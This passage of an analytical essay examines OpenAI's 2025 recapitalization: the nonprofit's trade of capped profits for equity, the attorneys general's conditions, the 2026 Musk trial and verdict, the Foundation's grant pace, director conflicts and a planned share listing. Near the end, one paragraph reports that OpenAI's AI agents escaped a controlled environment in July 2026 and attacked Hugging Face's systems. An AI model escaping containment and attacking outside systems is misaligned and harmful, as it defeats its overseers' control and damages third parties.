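The recapitalization gave the nonprofit earlier access to money, the advantage Taylor described with the phrase "before AGI arrives". The nonprofit reportedly had only about 2% of the equity in 2023, and most of its money would have come only after investors had reached their caps. The Foundation now holds ordinary shares, which already have value, and it can sell some without losing control. Altman said the nonprofit could now spend money "relatively quickly, unlike before". If the mission includes preparing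 society for AGI, money that arrives after AGI is much less useful. But OpenAI did not say when the Foundation would spend the $25 billion.

In exchange, the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely successful. It now gets about 26 cents of each dollar of profit beyond the old caps instead of the whole dollar, before counting the warrant described below and any dilution from new shares.

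Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the company eventually pays out and on the size of the combined caps. If investors were paid first, up to their caps, the old arrangement was better for the nonprofit whenever total payouts exceeded the combined caps divided by 0.74, or about 1.35 times the caps. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine once estimated the caps at about $272 billion, which puts the break-even point at about $368 billion. If the caps came to $1 trillion, it would be about $1.35 trillion.

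| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share, caps of $272 billion | Nonprofit's share, caps of $1 trillion | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

These calculations leave out the nonprofit's small stake below the caps, the warrant, and the greater value of money that comes sooner. The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is a moderate success, and far worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its leaders have said AGI could make it. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so outsiders cannot say where the crossing point was. Levine's figure is probably too low, because OpenAI has raised much more money since he made it.

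The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimated that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and thought a figure above $500 billion was plausible. He based both figures on his own guesses about future profits. His better argument is that even if new investors would accept only uncapped shares, OpenAI had no need to lift the caps for existing investors. One answer is that Microsoft could have blocked the deal, so OpenAI needed its agreement. Microsoft gave up some rights in return, including first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power.

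Microsoft also gained rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any AGI, which its old licence had excluded. The Foundation now has no special authority over AGI beyond its powers over safety and the choice of directors, a change that Not for Private Gain called "a poignant loss".

The warrant gives the Foundation back some of the upside, as a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That requires average growth of about 17% a year and, if the number of shares doesn't change, a company worth more than $5 trillion. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI did not publish the number of shares, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion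 at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the value of its stock.

Not for Private Gain warned that the warrant would tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. This seems overstated, because OpenAI describes the warrant as depending on the share price at the end of the 15 years, with no reward for reaching it early. The broader conflict remains, since a charity with nearly all its wealth in one company has a reason to want that company to grow. The old arrangement had the same conflict, arguably in a worse form, because it paid the nonprofit most if profits were enormous.

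### "The strongest representation of mission-focused governance"

Fried and Reiter know of only two AI companies where people whom investors did not choose can override investors for the sake of a mission, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Taylor's claim about the industry depends on how the two compare. At Anthropic, an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors, and the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. A large enough majority of stockholders can remove the trust's power, under what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". On paper, Taylor is right, because OpenAI's Foundation appoints every director and OpenAI's investors have no such switch.

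Fried and Reiter doubt that this is an advantage. They cite Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced an end to sales in Israeli-controlled territory. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and then gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal in 2023, which endangered OpenAI's investors and ended with Altman back in charge and most of the directors gone.

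Fried and Reiter also conclude that, apart from the caps, the 2025 structure is very similar to the old one, whereas Not for Private Gain describes a downgrade. These conclusions seem to contradict each other because they address different questions. Fried and Reiter find that investors mostly cannot stop directors who want to put the mission first. Not for Private Gain finds that nothing compels directors to put it first, except on safety and security.

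### Why the attorneys general accepted the terms

According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Kathy Jennings wanted the safety mission to come before the company's financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the deal to treat the nonprofit fairly in both money and access to technology. Under the deal, OpenAI Group must provide its models, research and staff to the Foundation without charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction, but her announcement included no estimate of what the nonprofit's old rights were worth.

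In the California memorandum, when Bonta agreed not to object, he relied on information from OpenAI, including its representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. His agreement also depended on OpenAI having left out no important facts. The first numbered term is a commitment to keep both headquarters in California. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. But Obsolete, citing The Wall Street Journal, noted that OpenAI executives had privately raised the possibility of leaving.

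Obsolete also objected that the law required OpenAI to show the change would advance its mission, and that two elected officials had made what was really a political decision. Both officials, however, reserved the right to act if OpenAI broke its commitments, and they can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission. The company must report publicly on its progress every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office each quarter. Not for Private Gain said this might produce more oversight in practice than the old structure had, even though the attorneys general now had authority over fewer of the company's decisions.

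## 2026: the leaders' case in court and in practice

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in a federal court in Oakland on April 27, 2026, six months after the recapitalization. Musk claimed that his early donations of $38 million had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached it and unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted the defendants to pay about $150 billion to the nonprofit and Altman and Brockman to be removed from their jobs, Hairsine reported. His lawyers argued that the for-profit company now "effectively controls the nonprofit", in the words of OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

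### What Altman and Taylor told the court

Altman defended himself mainly by pointing to the nonprofit's wealth. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that OpenAI could have raised its capital from donors, noting that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he could not have done anything to "get much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He also testified that after Musk stopped giving $5 million a quarter, he and Brockman had found only about $50 million from charitable backers (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

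That is a good answer to Molo's question, and it justifies setting up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, but it does much less to justify the 2025 terms. By then the nonprofit already controlled the subsidiary and owned all profits above the caps. The alternative to taking new shares was to keep that claim, which could also have been worth a great deal.

According to Hairsine, Altman also told the jury that he expected the nonprofit to do "even better" if OpenAI kept succeeding. This describes the 2019 structure better than the current one. Under the caps, the nonprofit's share of the proceeds would have grown with OpenAI's success. The Foundation's share will now grow relative to the other owners' only if its warrant pays out.

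Altman said OpenAI had removed the caps only after its leaders changed their view of what it needed to stay competitive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that his company now had a bigger stake than the nonprofit and attributed this to the risk it had taken, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). But Microsoft had invested its $13 billion by 2023, when its returns were still capped. A January 2023 memo projected a return of $92 billion, and the stake Microsoft received in 2025 was worth $135 billion. The risk justified a large return, but Microsoft's power to block the recapitalization more likely explains why OpenAI removed the cap two years later.

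Molo also asked why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees. Altman answered that its wealth was in shares it could not sell, and that it had lacked "access to assets and the ability to make grants until very recently". Taylor similarly testified that the recapitalization let the Foundation sell equity to pay for work such as Alzheimer's research, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial.

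The nonprofit did have about $14 million in cash at the start of 2025. That was too little to fund a major grant programme, but enough to pay a few people to monitor the company, which was the nonprofit's other job. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, testified to growing doubts at the time about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit, according to another report in The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman's answer explains why the nonprofit made few grants, but not why it employed nobody to help its directors supervise OpenAI.

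Altman said the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Taylor said the board had rejected Musk's 2025 bid on similar grounds. This argument is closer to the safeguard argument of 2023 than anything in Altman's May 2025 letter. It is still more an argument against Musk than an argument for a charity, since a company with many shareholders and no controlling owner would also keep AGI out of one person's control. Altman had been less firm during the founders' early negotiations, when he said in an email that he was open to Musk having control up to a certain milestone.

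Molo asked Altman whether he would ever fire himself, and Altman said, "I have no current plans to do so." The question was a little unfair, because OpenAI's bylaws leave that decision to directors who are not employees. The testimony about November 2023 was more damaging. Altman said he had agreed to return only if a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me" replaced the old one. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, said he had voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the turmoil would destroy the company. Hundreds of employees had said they would leave for Microsoft. Directors may have a clear legal right to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to use it without endangering the company.

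The evidence that Microsoft chose the new board was weaker. Nadella said Microsoft had suggested 14 people, and only one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director.

### Whether investors required the restructuring

Taylor told the jury that OpenAI's new corporate form could attract a broad range of investment, which "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission", according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial defends partnership with OpenAI*. He also testified that SoftBank and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had made the restructuring a condition of investing, according to *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* on the business news site JBizNews.

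SoftBank's payments fit that account. It committed up to $40 billion in March 2025 and paid $7.5 billion in April. It paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its own money on December 26, two months after the recapitalization closed, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring* reports that OpenAI had risked losing about $20 billion from SoftBank if it missed a year-end deadline. OpenAI's lawyers had described such conditions to the court in April 2025, so there is little reason to doubt they existed.

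SoftBank paid in full for shares in a company whose directors the Foundation appoints. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that by April 1, 2026 OpenAI had completed a deal to raise $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, by far its largest round. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. These investments are strong evidence for the open letter's argument that OpenAI could simplify its shares without ending nonprofit control, though investors might not have accepted the wider nonprofit control of 2019.

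### The verdict

On May 18 the nine jurors found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, and a claim that misses it fails whether or not it has merit. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI's leaders had broken it. Musk filed this case in August 2024, more than a year before the 2025 recapitalization, so a finding that he had waited too long must rest on earlier events. It cannot mean that the recapitalization was fair to the nonprofit or good for the mission.

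Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled whether the directors got enough for the profits above the caps, or whether the Foundation can now protect the mission. Musk's case was about what his donations obliged OpenAI to do, and those questions are mainly matters for the attorneys general. Rob Bonta declined to join the lawsuit, and he and Kathy Jennings still have the powers they kept in October 2025.

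### What the Foundation has done with its money

In March 2026, a month before the trial, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Taylor also announced the Foundation's first senior staff. Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving, would run life sciences. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, would run AI resilience.

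The resilience programme partly addresses Jan Leike's December 2024 complaint that the nonprofit's plans left out AI safety. It will start with children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models, where the Foundation plans to pay for independent testing and basic research. Leike had also wanted work on AI's effects on jobs, which now has its own programme.

The Foundation's first tax filing since the recapitalization shows that it gave away little of its wealth in 2025. It ended the year with about $167 billion, including $140.2 billion in OpenAI stock, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.025% of its year-end assets.

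2025 is a poor test because the Foundation had its new shares for only the last two months of the year. The 2026 figures are a better test. By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese summary of the Times report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Taylor's target looks achievable on time if commitments count, though the Foundation still has to pay out much of the money.

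The target was low, however. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The rule does not apply to it because it is not a private foundation, and a new organization would struggle to spend that much well. But at $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to meet its $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. Taylor had argued for the recapitalization by saying it would provide major resources before AGI arrives, and the pace is slow by that standard.

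Most of the foundation's wealth also exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* pointed out. In the same article, Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, one of the groups behind the April 2025 petition, asked whether the organization was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since the closing in October 2025. OpenAI gives the 26% figure only as of that date, and it has since agreed to sell a lot of new stock. If the $852 billion valuation includes the $122 billion of new money, and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake would shrink to between 22% and 23%, depending on whether Amazon's conditional money has arrived. That stake would be worth about $190 billion, much more than at the closing and close to the $200 billion Altman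 mentioned in court. Shares issued to staff would reduce the percentage further.

### New directors and old conflicts

OpenAI appointed three people to the Foundation's board in 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince, both bank chief executives, joined in July and also became directors of OpenAI Group. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, in September. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

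Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and evaluated advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation said when announcing his appointment that he took seriously the possibility of catastrophic risks from AI and had been "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". It said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano wrote that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem" and that this made the committee's job more important.

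He remains a senior adviser at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His role on the SSC therefore deprives the government of his help in testing AI models.

*OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics published in October 2026, called the appointment the "bare minimum" under the California memorandum. It noted that Christiano arrived about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, and that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

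The count is right, but the judgement of OpenAI's choice of Christiano is too harsh. The memorandum did not require someone with his record, and OpenAI could have met the deadline by appointing a more compliant director. The July appointments are better evidence for the critics. OpenAI had two seats to fill and could have given either to someone with no duties to the company's shareholders. Instead it added two shared directors, and then one Foundation-only director.

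The report card also lists directors' interests in companies that do business with OpenAI:

- Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI power.
- Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

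The report card puts Altman's stakes in about nine such companies at more than $2 billion in total. It also says the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked securities regulators to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

The report card calls this "self-dealing", but the interests it lists are not enough to show that. A director who owns part of a supplier can leave the negotiation to others, and Altman testified that he had disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. But recusal works only if the remaining directors are willing and able to question the deal. Those directors include Taylor and D'Angelo, who have interests of their own.

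### The mission's wording and the safety committee

According to the report card, OpenAI "quietly dropped" references to safety from its mission when it restructured. The accusation refers to the nonprofit's tax filing, which no longer includes the word "safely" in its description of the mission. The change matters less than the accusation suggests, because OpenAI had long stated its mission elsewhere as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without that word, and the filing now matches. Still, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, and a mission that named safety would give them and the attorneys general firmer wording to cite.

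The report card is also wrong that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams after changing the wording. One of the four was the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded soon after Sutskever left in May 2024, well over a year before the recapitalization. In the report card's own longer account, the closures span roughly two years, a pattern that may still be worrying.

Closing internal teams leaves more work for the SSC. The best public evidence that it uses its authority is still Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delays it requested. Outsiders can't judge whether those were the right cases, or how often the committee should have intervened but didn't.

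The committee's resources are a more practical worry. The memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, and the report card repeats a concern that Not For Private Gain first raised about relying on a handful of part-time directors. Taylor's March update named five senior hires, all for grant programmes, finance or operations. Christiano adds expertise to the committee, but he also has another job.

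In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California attorney general's office is investigating. The SSC oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the inquiry may show whether the committee knew enough about the company's internal work to intervene.

### The planned share listing

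On June 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company files with US securities regulators before selling shares to the public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company had not decided when to list. In October the report card still described OpenAI as on a path to listing. OpenAI has a large incentive to list, since $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on a listing or on reaching a technological milestone.

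A public listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would keep its Class N stock however many ordinary shares the public bought. New shares would dilute the Foundation's financial stake again, but its own shares would be much easier to sell, which would help it spend faster.

The other shareholders' power to remove a few directors may already have changed. Removal takes two-thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation, and in October 2025 Microsoft held enough of those votes to block any attempt. If Microsoft bought none of the shares in the $122 billion round, it now holds about 30% of them, too little to block a removal alone. A stock market listing would reduce that share further and spread the votes among many more owners, who would find it hard to reach two-thirds.

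Lawsuits are a more likely source of pressure. While OpenAI is unlisted, shareholders need about $17 billion worth of stock between them, at a valuation of $852 billion, to sue over how its directors balance profit and mission. Once it is listed, $2 million worth will be enough. Some shareholders may want the directors to give the mission more weight, and others less. The company's certificate protects directors from investors' complaints about safety and security decisions, so most such suits would probably concern matters like pricing and partnerships, where the directors still have to weigh shareholders' interests.
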